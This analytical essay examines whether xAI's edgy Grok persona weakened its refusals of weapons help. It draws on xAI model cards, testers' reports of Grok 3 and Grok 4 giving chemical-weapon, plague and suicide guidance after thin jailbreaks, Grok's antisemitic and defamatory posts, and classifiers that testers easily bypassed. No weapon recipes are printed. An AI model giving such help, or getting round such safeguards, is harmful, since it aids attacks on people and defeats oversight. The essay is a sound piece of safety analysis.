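# Offensive speech and dangerous help in xAI's Grok: does loosening one limit loosen the other?

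## Two kinds of limit and four ways they could be linked

Grok is a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Elon Musk founded its developer, xAI, in 2023, and the company uses the business name SpaceXAI in some of its 2026 documents. xAI presents Grok as a chatbot that answers questions its rivals avoid, but also says it should refuse to help anyone build a weapon. In 2025 testers reported that Grok 3 and then Grok 4 gave guidance on making chemical weapons, and xAI added safeguards afterwards.

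Those events may show that training a model to be edgy also makes it, unintentionally, more willing to help with serious harm. Any developer who wants an uninhibited chatbot would then end up with a less safe one. The other possibility is that the chemical-weapon answers had a more ordinary cause, unrelated to Grok's offensive speech. Deciding between these explanations requires separating two kinds of limit that people commonly lump together as "guardrails".

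### The words themselves, or the attack they make easier

Offensive-speech limits are rules that stop a model from saying things that insult, shock or take sides. The objection is to the words themselves, because any harm from a slur or a cruel joke about somebody's religion comes from people reading it.

Hazardous-assistance limits are rules that stop a model from giving help that makes a serious physical or digital attack easier. The main cases are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The objection is to what a reader could do with the text, which may itself be dull. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, can read like any other page of a chemistry manual.

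Nothing in the definitions ties one limit to the other, so a model can be open or closed on each:

| | Closed on hazards | Open on hazards |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed on speech** | Declines to write a cruel joke about a religion; declines to explain how to make a nerve agent | Declines the joke; politely explains how to make the nerve agent |
| **Open on speech** | Writes the joke; declines to explain the nerve agent | Writes the joke; explains the nerve agent |

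xAI's stated aim is the bottom-left cell. The top-right cell looks odd, but good manners are no evidence of safety, and a model with a prim tone can still give away a recipe.

xAI draws its own line in a different place, by the intent of the person asking. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety and capability report on the model, Grok 4 should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others, with extra emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) adds the other half of the aim: the model should do this "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". Over-refusal means declining a request that is harmless or legitimate.

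A rule that looked only at intent could let a model give a hazardous answer about weapons to anyone whose question seemed innocent. A student and a poisoner can ask a question in the same words, and xAI concedes that a model often cannot tell malice from curiosity. In *Safety Instructions*, the GitHub user pre63 posted an unofficial copy of a Grok 4 system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). The prompt partly closes this gap by limiting Grok to high-level answers, without actionable details, when users ask general questions about forbidden activities. It also forbids help with CBRN weapons, but permits politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated and has Grok avoid lecturing users who ask "something edgy". If the copy is genuine, xAI put the combination in the table's bottom-left cell into a single set of instructions.

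### Content that fits neither side

Extremist propaganda is offensive speech, but it can also help people carry out attacks. A rant praising a massacre is mostly offensive speech, while a leaflet that recruits people for another massacre, names targets and tells readers what to bring is much closer to hazardous assistance.

Self-harm instructions are practical help with serious injury, but they endanger the person asking and don't attack anyone else. A bare refusal is also a poor response. A model fails the self-harm test in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) if it declines without directing the user to help. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, criticizes Grok in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) for not directing users to resources or trusted adults except after the most explicit mentions of self-harm.

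Sexual images of real people are hard to classify for another reason. The image itself offends, as speech can, but making one without consent also harms a particular person. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over such images.

The unofficial Grok 4 prompt shows how easily a two-sided scheme loses these cases. Its list of forbidden activities covers terrorist acts but has no entry for propaganda. It has none for self-harm, and none for sexual images of real adults, though it forbids sexual material involving children in any form. (xAI did cover self-harm elsewhere, with a filter.)

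In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, said that a developer that draws no hard line at unpleasant material gets "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Permissive speech can lead to real harm in this way without anything unusual happening inside the model, because more requests are borderline and so more are wrongly allowed. This link is plausible for sexual images, where legal and illegal material can look alike. It is much less plausible for nerve agents, because requests for help with them don't resemble requests for rude jokes. The best evidence on whether one limit affects the other therefore comes from the clear cases, with insults, slurs and partisan jokes on one side and weapons and cyberattacks on the other.

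### Where a refusal comes from

A user who asks for help making a nerve agent and is refused cannot tell which safeguard produced the refusal. It could have come from at least three places, and developers generally use several safeguards together. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists harmlessness training, refusal techniques, and monitoring of inputs and outputs among the usual safeguards.

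Refusal training changes the model itself, using examples or rewards to teach it which requests to decline. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI trained Grok 4.1 on demonstrations of appropriate responses to both benign and harmful requests. The benign requests matter because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse far too much. For Grok 4.20, xAI described two stages. It first trained the model on sample answers that reason through the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning, in which a grading process rewards the model's better answers. The second stage again used both benign and harmful requests, to help the model tell them apart more accurately.

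The system prompt adds instructions when the model is used, without changing the trained model. xAI found that when the system prompt included the refusal policy, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the policy and refused far more harmful requests. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI puts a fixed reminder of the safety policy at the start of every prompt that outside software sends to the model through the company's API.

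This layer is quick and easy to change, but it works because the model follows instructions, so other instructions can undo it. In an automated audit, xAI had another system put Grok 4.20 through invented scenarios and measured how often the model cooperated with misuse during multi-step tasks. The rate was 18% in the ordinary condition and 32% under a system prompt that encouraged misuse. For the older Grok 4, it was 16% in both. xAI attributes the change to Grok 4.20 being better at following system prompts. A refusal that depends on instructions is therefore only as reliable as those instructions, and it is weak evidence of what the model would do without them.

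An input filter is a separate program or model that checks a request and can block it before the main model answers. The filters on Grok 4 covered biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Because the filter acts first, the main model's tone doesn't affect whether a request for a nerve agent is blocked. A company can therefore make its chatbot as crude as it likes and still block most plain requests for weapons.

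A filter will not block every dangerous request, because it covers only the topics its developer chose and users can disguise what they ask. For Grok 4.20, xAI claimed only that its filter blocked almost all *direct* requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 has filters on "some deployment surfaces", which implies that others have none. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* objects that xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how well they worked.

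xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), an early version of its risk policy, listed other arrangements the company might use, including filters on the model's output and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity that leads to a hazardous answer.

These layers make it hard to infer the model's behavior from the product's. A crude chatbot that refuses weapons requests might contain a model robustly trained to refuse, or one that would comply but sits behind a good filter. In the second case, crude training could still have damaged the model's refusals. Outside testers can sometimes separate the layers' effects. LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* attributes that model's refusals on a biosecurity test mainly to the model and not to input classifiers. xAI promotes LatchBio's results in its own announcement, so the finding would be more convincing if a second tester confirmed it. To see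 whether a change of tone alters hazardous assistance, though, a tester needs to compare the model before and after the change, with the filters off and the same system prompt.

### Four explanations for a model that is loose on both

Suppose a model tells the offensive joke and also explains how to make the nerve agent. The simplest explanation is that the developer's policy deliberately permits both. If so, that permission should appear in the written rules, the system prompts and the instructions to the people who write and grade training answers. The developer would also probably be slow to treat a weapons answer as a fault.

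There is some evidence of this kind for sexual and provocative content. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, reported for the Washington Post that xAI embraced sexualised material, asked staff to sign a waiver about working with it, and ignored internal warnings. On weapons, xAI's own documents point the other way. Its draft risk policy of February 2025 already included training Grok to refuse help with highly injurious misuse, and six months later xAI listed earlier models' "willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" as undesirable. A written policy is weak evidence of what a company did, but it counts against the view that xAI meant Grok to answer such requests.

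In a milder version, a developer tolerates some hazardous answers to avoid over-refusal. In a news post on Grok and biology, SpaceXAI rates the risk of refusing routine biological work "as equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". That position could explain lapses on ambiguous laboratory questions, but it would hardly explain instructions for making a nerve agent.

Another possibility is neglect: the developer never decided to allow weapons help, but did little safety work and didn't train the model to refuse. If so, there should be other signs of haste, and the model should have weak resistance to jailbreaks (wording designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse). Most importantly, the developer should be able to add weapons refusals later without changing the tone, because the tone didn't cause the model to give weapons help.

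*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) documents one such sign. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, Ian Bicking argued that even if a change to the system prompt had unlocked the behaviour, its ability to do so revealed "a much looser approach to model safety" (quoted in Willison, 2025). His argument relies on the claim, which he did not test, that no such change could push other companies' models so far. It also concerns offensive speech, so it applies to weapons only by analogy.

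xAI (2026) writes in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". If that was also true of the earlier models, then the simplest form of neglect, leaving out the safety work, would not by itself produce a model that answers freely, and something else must have weakened the natural refusals. But xAI gives no figures there to support the claim, and the behaviour that testers reported from Grok 3 and Grok 4 is some reason to doubt that it applied to them.

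The persona explanation is one way the two limits could be linked. A persona is the character that a model's answers imply, such as a polite assistant or a crude provocateur. Training on edgy answers might teach the model not only to talk that way but also to continue as the sort of character who would. In much of the text models learn from, characters who sneer at rules about speech also sneer at other rules. On this view, training the tone alone makes the model comply with more harmful requests, even if there are no weapons in the training data. The effect should grow as the character gets nastier and shrink when the developer restores a polite one.

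This applies to Grok only if its manner comes at least partly from training and not only from a system prompt, though a prompt can also set up a persona. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* gives some evidence of such training, reporting that xAI told its data labelers in training documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". That establishes that xAI trained Grok's stance on contested topics, but not that Grok learned a malicious character, since a model can express unfashionable opinions politely.

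The last explanation is a shared mechanism, which requires no change in the model's character. A model may refuse to write a slur and refuse to help make a nerve agent through the same internal machinery, such as a general tendency to refuse that many kinds of request can trigger. Training the model to stop refusing offensive requests would then weaken its weapons refusals too, even if its tone stayed polite. Training it harder to refuse weapons requests should likewise make it refuse more requests for jokes.

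An experimenter can separate these last two explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could train one copy of a model to be crude on ordinary subjects, leaving its refusals alone, and another to comply with offensive requests in a courteous voice. If the crude copy then answers more weapons questions, that favours the persona explanation, while an increase in the courteous copy favours a shared mechanism, and the experiment could find both.

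Only the persona and shared-mechanism explanations involve spillover, in which training or prompting meant only to loosen limits on offensive speech also makes the model give more hazardous help. In the other two explanations, deliberate choice and neglect, the company causes both kinds of looseness, and neither causes the other. Comparing developers therefore cannot show on its own whether spillover occurs. If the companies with the rudest models also had the most dangerous ones, careless management would explain the pattern as well as spillover would.

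A successful repair is ambiguous evidence too. Suppose a developer adds weapons refusals and the model stays as rude as before. Neglect predicts this result, but spillover is also compatible with it, because spillover is only a claim about what happens when a developer loosens speech and does nothing else. If the repair was a filter, the underlying model may not have changed. If it was training on examples from both sides of the boundary, the developer may have taught the model to separate two things it would otherwise have linked. With enough counter-training, a developer whose model is prone to spillover could still end up in the bottom-left cell.

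## 2023 to early 2025: Grok is sold as unfiltered and Grok 3 gives chemical-weapon guidance

From the start, xAI marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer what its rivals refused. Most of its promises concerned opinions and tone, but xAI and Musk often worded them broadly enough to cover any subject. If they meant only opinions and tone, the chemical-weapon answers of February 2025 were a failure by xAI's own standards, but if they meant every subject, such help was close to what xAI intended.

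### "Spicy questions" and a promise of safeguards

In its launch text, *Announcing Grok* (3 November 2023), xAI said it intended Grok to answer "almost anything", including "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. "Almost anything" sets no limit on subject matter. xAI didn't define "spicy", but the rest of the text is about manners and politics: Grok has wit and a rebellious streak, people who hate humour should stay away, and AI tools should be useful to people of all political views. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok*, Musk called Grok "based & loves sarcasm", where "based" is online slang for holding unfashionable opinions without caring who minds.

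The same text contains two limits. xAI wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and it said it would work towards reliable safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use", a commitment CryptoSlate quoted in its coverage of the launch. xAI therefore intended from the beginning to exclude the worst kinds of dangerous help, but it did not claim that Grok already had these safeguards. It described the product as a very early beta, the best it could do with two months of training.

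Musk's own advertising was looser. Over the launch weekend he posted examples of Grok's answers, which the journalist Emily Rella described as including step-by-step recipes for illicit drugs. The best-known example, about cocaine, was a joke that gave mock steps and then advised against trying it. Making drugs also isn't an attack on anyone, so the post falls outside hazardous-assistance limits. Still, it promoted Grok with a subject that other chatbots refuse. Musk added that Grok gave only information that anybody could find with an ordinary web search. xAI later wrote a version of this defence of giving practical help into its risk policy.

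Early Grok also had a "fun mode", which gave its answers the joking manner of the launch text. The name described only a tone. The meaning of "truth-seeking" is less clear. Musk said he wanted "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Tech Newsday's *Musk Launches AI chatbot Grok*. Taken literally, that aim excludes only false answers, so a developer that wants to withhold a correct recipe for a nerve agent needs some other principle for doing so.

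### Grok 3 and political correctness

Musk made the intended contrast clearer when he presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025. He said xAI was building a "maximally truth-seeking AI", "even if that truth is sometimes at odds with what ..." (RNZ, 2025). According to Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025), the livestream also covered the wish for a chatbot that did not need to be politically correct. Both statements are about opinions that people might dislike.

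Other promises were about tone or were vague. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Musk had promised unfiltered answers and that xAI's FAQ described an "Unhinged Mode". That name suggests a way of talking, but "unfiltered" is the broadest word in this marketing, and a user could reasonably have taken it to include chemistry.

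xAI's written announcement was more sober. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), dated 19 February, the company used the language of truth-seeking for DeepSearch, a feature that searches the web, reasons about conflicting claims and writes a report. There the phrase means research. xAI published scores for mathematics, coding and science, but none for how often Grok 3 refused harmful requests. Leading AI companies usually publish safety findings in a report alongside a new model, as Fortune (2025) noted in its later coverage of Grok 4. xAI also said that it was still training the models it was releasing, and Musk told viewers to expect some imperfections at first and to wait a week if they wanted something more polished.

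### A weapons policy for models that did not yet exist

xAI did have a weapons policy by then, in draft. In May 2024 it had joined fifteen other companies in signing the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. xAI released its draft risk management framework that month, about a week before the Grok 3 announcement, though the copy on its website carries the date 20 February.

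In the draft, xAI's central commitment was that Grok would apply heightened safeguards to requests that pose a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of large-scale violence, terrorism, or the use, development or spread of weapons of mass destruction. One example is a request for step-by-step instructions for committing mass violence. The draft concentrates on events that would kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, from CBRN weapons or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI also planned to have its own staff and outside specialists attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. The draft doesn't restrict rude, partisan or shocking speech, so the limit xAI set on paper matches the one its 2023 marketing had vaguely described.

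xAI would make exceptions for vetted users, such as safety auditors, and for answers made up of information that is already "readily and easily available, including by an internet search". The second exception makes Musk's 2023 defence a policy. It is partly reasonable, because refusing to repeat an encyclopedia protects nobody. But a model that gathers scattered public facts, puts them in order and adds a list of suppliers can save an attacker a good deal of work, and xAI gave no test for distinguishing that kind of help from a simple lookup.

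A larger gap was that the policy did not apply to Grok 3. xAI limited the draft to future systems "not currently in development" and used the name "Grok" only for those systems. So even the draft's statement that xAI trains Grok to refuse help with highly injurious misuse did not describe any model people could use in February 2025.

xAI also left the thresholds for its tests of hazardous knowledge unfinished, writing each as "X%" with an example beside it. For one test of practical virology, the example was 15%. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on that test, and the best language model of January 2025 scored 35.4%, so a 15% threshold would be demanding if xAI adopted it. The table covers biology and cyberattacks but not chemistry. The tests also mainly measure what a model knows or can do, so a developer could run them all without learning how the model responds when someone asks for help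 making a weapon.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged on 19 February that xAI, like most signatories, had not met every part of the Seoul promise. Users were already trying Grok 3 by then.

### What Linus Ekenstam reported

Linus Ekenstam, a self-described AI evangelist who co-founded a sales software company, wrote on X that Grok 3 had given him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" for making chemical weapons of mass destruction. He said the material included step-by-step guides and a full list of suppliers, and that the compound could kill millions of people. VentureBeat covered his claims in a story about Grok 3's system prompt. In another post, on 24 February, he said Grok had also produced several plans for assassinating Musk.

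The Daily Dot reported that another user, ClarkMcDo, described a conversation that began with how to get away with dealing drugs and moved on to making them, then to nerve gas. Other people reported getting help with petrol bombs and 3D-printed guns. As early as January, before Grok 3 was released, X users had pointed out that Grok would explain how to make explosives at home and link to the ingredients on Amazon.

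Ekenstam said in a video that he and about nine others had been trying to reach xAI to ask it to remove some of the material or switch Grok off for a time. ClarkMcDo complained that the Grok team ignored private messages, and set out to make the problem trend instead. After the public outcry, xAI added safeguards that blocked direct requests within days. Ekenstam then reported that the first of these seemed to be working, though it was "still possible to work around some of it". The developer Fabian Frank Werner, in *Elon’s Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…*, relays a similar update that the limits had become much harder to get round.

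Much of the story rests on the word of the people who told it. Neither VentureBeat nor the Daily Dot reports that a chemist checked the instructions. The hundreds of pages could be full of errors, because language models can invent details and state them as confidently as real ones. ClarkMcDo also said that Grok devised and named a chemical weapon of its own, which is some reason for doubt, since a novel weapon improvised in a chat may well be fiction. The other answers could still be harmful, but a long and specific answer isn't necessarily a usable one.

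It is also unclear how testers got these answers. One tester whose results the Daily Dot describes used an easy jailbreak, which suggests that Grok 3 refused at least some plain requests. The coverage omits Ekenstam's exact prompts and whether he used DeepSearch, which could have assembled the material from public web pages. Nobody published a comparison with rival models on the same prompts, so the reports can't establish how unusual Grok 3 was. The OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident, but the entry is an automated summary of press reports, not independent confirmation.

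The reports support the narrower claim that several people independently got Grok 3, without great effort, to engage with requests that xAI's own draft put among the most serious. This matters for judging xAI's limits even if the chemistry was wrong, because a model that gives incorrect help with a nerve agent has still failed to refuse.

### Policy, neglect or spillover

The Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, wrote at the time that xAI seemed to be embracing an unfiltered approach and had apparently skipped the weeks or months of adversarial testing that other companies do before a release. Embracing an unfiltered approach suggests a deliberate policy, while skipping the testing suggests neglect.

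xAI probably did not have a deliberate policy of answering weapons requests. It had written down its objection to catastrophic misuse in 2023, and again in the draft framework days before the outcry, when it had no scandal to respond to. It also blocked the answers quickly, though it could have defended them under its exception for public information by saying that they only repeated what was on the web. The fix is ambiguous on its own, because a company that had knowingly allowed such answers might also retreat once they became embarrassing. The marketing and the exception do give some support to the idea that xAI allowed such answers deliberately.

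Neglect explains more of the details. xAI released a model that it was still training and published no safety results with it. Users had shown the explosives problem a month earlier. Testers say they could not get the company's attention privately, as one would expect if it had no good way to receive such warnings. xAI also had weak control over Grok's system prompt. The same week, users found an instruction telling Grok 3 to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for confirmation. Critics doubted his account, but if it was accurate, one person could change a flagship product's instructions without anyone checking.

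xAI had promised an updated safety framework within three months, but Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that it missed the 10 May deadline. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still advising xAI to bring its draft up to the standard of Anthropic and OpenAI. The final version appeared in August. This delay is weaker evidence than the release without safety results, because a late document doesn't cause a model to answer questions about nerve gas, but it is consistent with a company that put safety work second.

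None of this rules out spillover. Grok was coarser than its competitors, and Wiggers describes it as cursing without much restraint. In its haste, xAI could have missed a side effect of that coarseness. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 3 put Trump first when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, so xAI had evidently not trained it very thoroughly into the politics that Musk wanted. This is only weak evidence against spillover, because the persona explanation depends on Grok's crudeness, and a model can be crude without sharing its owner's politics.

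Nobody has published a comparison of Grok 3 with a politer version. xAI's fix for the weapons answers doesn't show whether loosening one limit loosened the other, because the company did not explain what it had changed. For the death-penalty answers, it added a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting, and said a permanent fix would follow once it had found the cause. It may have handled the weapons answers the same way, without changing the model itself.

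## July 2025: antisemitic posts and Grok 4's nerve-agent answers

In July 2025, Grok failed on both kinds of limit. On 8 July its account on X, the social network that xAI owns, praised Hitler. On 10 and 11 July a tester got the newly released Grok 4 to give instructions for making nerve agents. xAI traced the posts to a few lines of a prompt, so it is possible to examine whether the two failures had the same cause by checking whether those lines could also have produced the nerve-agent answers.

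### The posts on X

On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Over the same holiday weekend xAI changed Grok's published instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes the new line, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The published prompt added that such claims should be well substantiated.

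At first the results were only partisan. For example, Grok wrote in reply to one user that electing more Democrats would be detrimental. Then, in answers about Hollywood that VentureBeat quoted, it wrote that Jewish executives still dominate the major studios and that critics connect this with progressive content in films.

By Tuesday 8 July Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the videogame Wolfenstein, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. NPR found that the screenshot appears to come from a video posted on TikTok in 2021, and the account seems to have no connection with the woman. NDTV's *What Is MechaHitler?* describes another post, in which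 Grok named Hitler as the 20th-century figure best suited to deal with the floods. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts.

Members of both houses of Congress told Musk in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than a hundred times within an hour. That is hard to explain as users tricking Grok in a handful of threads. A few screenshots alone would prove little, because users provoked some of the antisemitic posts on purpose and a message to Grok can contain instructions that a screenshot doesn't show.

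xAI began deleting posts and took the line about politically incorrect claims out of the published prompt. On Tuesday evening it froze Grok's X account, though people could still talk to the chatbot on its private tab, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported. Early accounts suggested that only the public version had behaved this way.

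The model behind the posts was almost certainly Grok 3. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, after freezing the account. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, attributes the posts to Grok 3, Nolan attributes them to an earlier version of Grok, and The New Arab describes Grok 4 as unrelated to the update that preceded the posts. The two models are easy to confuse because Grok 4 later gave its surname as "MechaHitler". According to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 15 July, Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found the meme about the earlier posts. xAI changed Grok 4's prompts to stop this.

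### xAI blames three lines of a prompt

On 12 July xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and said that the faulty update had been active for sixteen hours. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. The company had run ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to find which part produces a behaviour. These pointed to three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating the content of the original post.

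Only one of these lines is about giving offence. xAI particularly blamed the instruction to follow a user's tone, which led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, "including any unsavory posts", instead of answering responsibly or refusing. The prompt therefore not only permitted rude opinions but also had Grok take on the character of the user it was replying to, who on X could be a neo-Nazi.

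xAI published no results from the ablations. Outsiders also had little chance to check them in advance, because, as Willison noted, the three lines were not in the prompts that xAI had posted on GitHub. His own first guess had included the published line about politically incorrect claims. Wyatt Walls, who was following the changes on X, pointed to a larger prompt edit two days earlier, in which xAI had removed warnings to treat X posts and search results with caution. He also read Musk's posts as a sign that xAI was fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples. The Decoder reported that Musk wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI had disclosed little about its training data or methods. xAI's account is plausible, but it is one company's unpublished finding about its own mistake.

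xAI also claimed that the root cause was an update to code "upstream" of the bot and was "independent of the underlying language model", in words that Wccftech quotes. This may be right about where xAI made the change, but the model still wrote the posts. An ablation can show that Grok would not have praised Hitler without those lines. It cannot show that another company's model would have praised Hitler with them.

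In May, Grok had already brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions and expressed scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an unauthorized modification and promised extra checks so that nobody could change Grok's prompts without review. In July it blamed its own update. Either the three lines passed review or the review didn't cover that code. xAI called the code it removed "deprecated", meaning obsolete, which suggests an accident more than a plan. The members of Congress asked what had happened to the promised checks and whether xAI had seen signs of antisemitism before it released the update.

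### Grok 4 recognizes the danger and answers anyway

At the Grok 4 livestream, the day after the posts, Musk called the model "better than PhD level in every subject" (*Musk’s Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise*). xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Within two days, a pseudonymous tester, Eleventhsavi0r, was trying dangerous requests on it, and later described the results on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Zvi relayed the results in his AI newsletter, *AI #125*.

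The tester complained that Grok 4 went far beyond any reasonable meaning of "unfiltered", but had no objection to a leading model writing pornography or expressing politically incorrect opinions. The test is more useful here than criticism from people who also disliked Grok's politics, because the tester already separated offensive speech from dangerous help.

| Subject | What the tester reported | Limit it concerns |
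|---|---|---|
| Two nerve agents, tabun and VX | Detailed instructions for both | Hazardous assistance |
| Plague bacteria | Help with growing them | Hazardous assistance |
| Nuclear weapons | A guide that the tester thought not very actionable | Hazardous assistance |
| Fentanyl | Full instructions for making it | Neither: illegal, but not an attack |
| Extremist propaganda | A long Arabic text calling for mass killing | Between the two |
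| Suicide | Step-by-step instructions for one method | Neither: the danger is to the user |

The tester used at most a thin excuse for asking, with no role-play, gradual escalation or other elaborate jailbreak. In February, at least one person had used an easy jailbreak to get dangerous answers from Grok 3. The tester said Grok 3 had also given nerve-agent instructions under some conditions and produced propaganda under most. The weakness therefore predated Grok 4, though it may have become easier to exploit.

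Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in text before answering, and the tester could see a summary of that text. The summary for tabun described the request as dangerous and illegal, but Grok then researched the subject and answered. It also provided a guide to nuclear weapons after writing that such a guide was dangerous and legally restricted. The summary for plague was unrelated to the subject and showed that Grok had searched X for xAI's announcements.

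The tester concluded that Grok knew what users were asking and did it anyway. If so, Grok could tell that a request was dangerous, rather than mistaking a poisoner for a student, but its training had not made it act on that. A summary is an imperfect guide to what drives a model's answer, but it is hard to see how Grok could have written those words without detecting any danger.

The tester did not try malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons, though they guessed that nothing would stop Grok from helping with the weapons. They did not report how often Grok answered or how rival models responded to the same requests. They also said they had no interest in the contents of the instructions, so whether the chemistry was correct is as uncertain as it was for Grok 3. The test therefore does not fully support the claim that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails", but the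 tester did find several serious failures without much searching.

xAI soon responded. By 15 July it had added what the tester called rudimentary keyword-based classifiers, programs that block requests containing particular words. The tester understood them to cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm. All the methods in the post still worked. On 16 July, after a short conversation with Vincent Stark of xAI's safety staff, the tester could find no further safeguards.

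The tester added in a comment that xAI had not intended Grok to give these answers, and that the classifiers meant to catch them worked badly. This account is second-hand at best, but it is evidence that xAI did not have a policy of allowing weapons help. The July repair was only a filter, so it reveals little about the model's own refusals.

### The missing safety report

Researchers at rival companies complained that without a model card nobody outside xAI could tell what safety work it had done. Al-Sibai collected their remarks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their own safety reporting, but said they at least did something to test models before release and document the results. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called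 xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said it was "unclear if any safety training was done". He said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 could be easily jailbroken but "at least sometimes requires jailbreak".

Both men work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but the facts they relied on were easy to check. xAI had published no card, and it did not answer Nolan's questions about whether one existed. It had promised in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities, inappropriate uses and risk assessments.

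Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. His reply also didn't address Barak's main doubt, because capability tests don't show whether a model will refuse. Marks asked whether the evaluation results would seem to call for extra safeguards.

Some people who worry about AI thought the whole argument was misplaced. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked readers not to confuse existential risk, here meaning future AI systems taking power from humanity, with "brand safety", a company's interest in keeping its product from saying ugly things. On this view, the danger comes from how capable a model is, and training a model not to say hideous things does nothing to stop a much more capable successor from seizing control. AI Lab Watch partly agrees.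 In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it calls xAI's approach to misuse disappointing but "much less important" than the company's thinking about models that pursue their own goals.

Another commenter accepted that capability matters more than whether a model hands over a nerve-gas formula, but thought Grok's failure to refuse was evidence of negligence at xAI. A later reply pointed out that xAI itself says safeguards, not a lack of knowledge, keep Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical weapons. If those safeguards don't work, the reply argued, xAI has failed at a basic task it set itself. xAI made its claim about safeguards in its August model card, so the July test can't refute it. But the claim does show that xAI regards weapons refusals as more than a matter of reputation.

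The "brand safety" objection also treats limits on offensive speech and limits on dangerous help as the same thing. The term describes embarrassing posts reasonably well, although those posts also harmed the people Grok defamed. But instructions for a nerve agent are not a branding problem, because they could help somebody kill people whether or not AI ever threatens humanity as a whole.

In the thread that Zvi reproduces, Barak argued that everyday safety and catastrophic risk often "require exercising the same muscles": testing models, publishing results, researching remedies and monitoring products after release. This links the two limits through the company's practices, since a developer that doesn't test a prompt before millions of people see its effects may not test weapons refusals either.

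### Whether one cause could explain both failures

The three lines that xAI blamed for the posts cannot explain what Grok 4 told the tester. xAI said the lines were part of the software behind Grok's X account and were active for sixteen hours. It had frozen that account before it released Grok 4. Testers had also got chemical-weapon help from Grok 3 in February, months before the update. If an edgy manner did weaken Grok 4's refusals, it must have done so through training or Grok 4's own system prompt.

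Grok 4's prompt could have linked the offensive speech to the dangerous help. The unofficial copy that pre63 posted permits politically incorrect claims, much like the line xAI withdrew on 8 July, but it also forbids help with chemical weapons. If the tester's Grok 4 had the same prompt, it failed to follow a direct instruction, and permission to voice unpopular opinions would be an unlikely reason for that. The copy may also date from after the test, in which case xAI could have added the prohibition because of the July answers.

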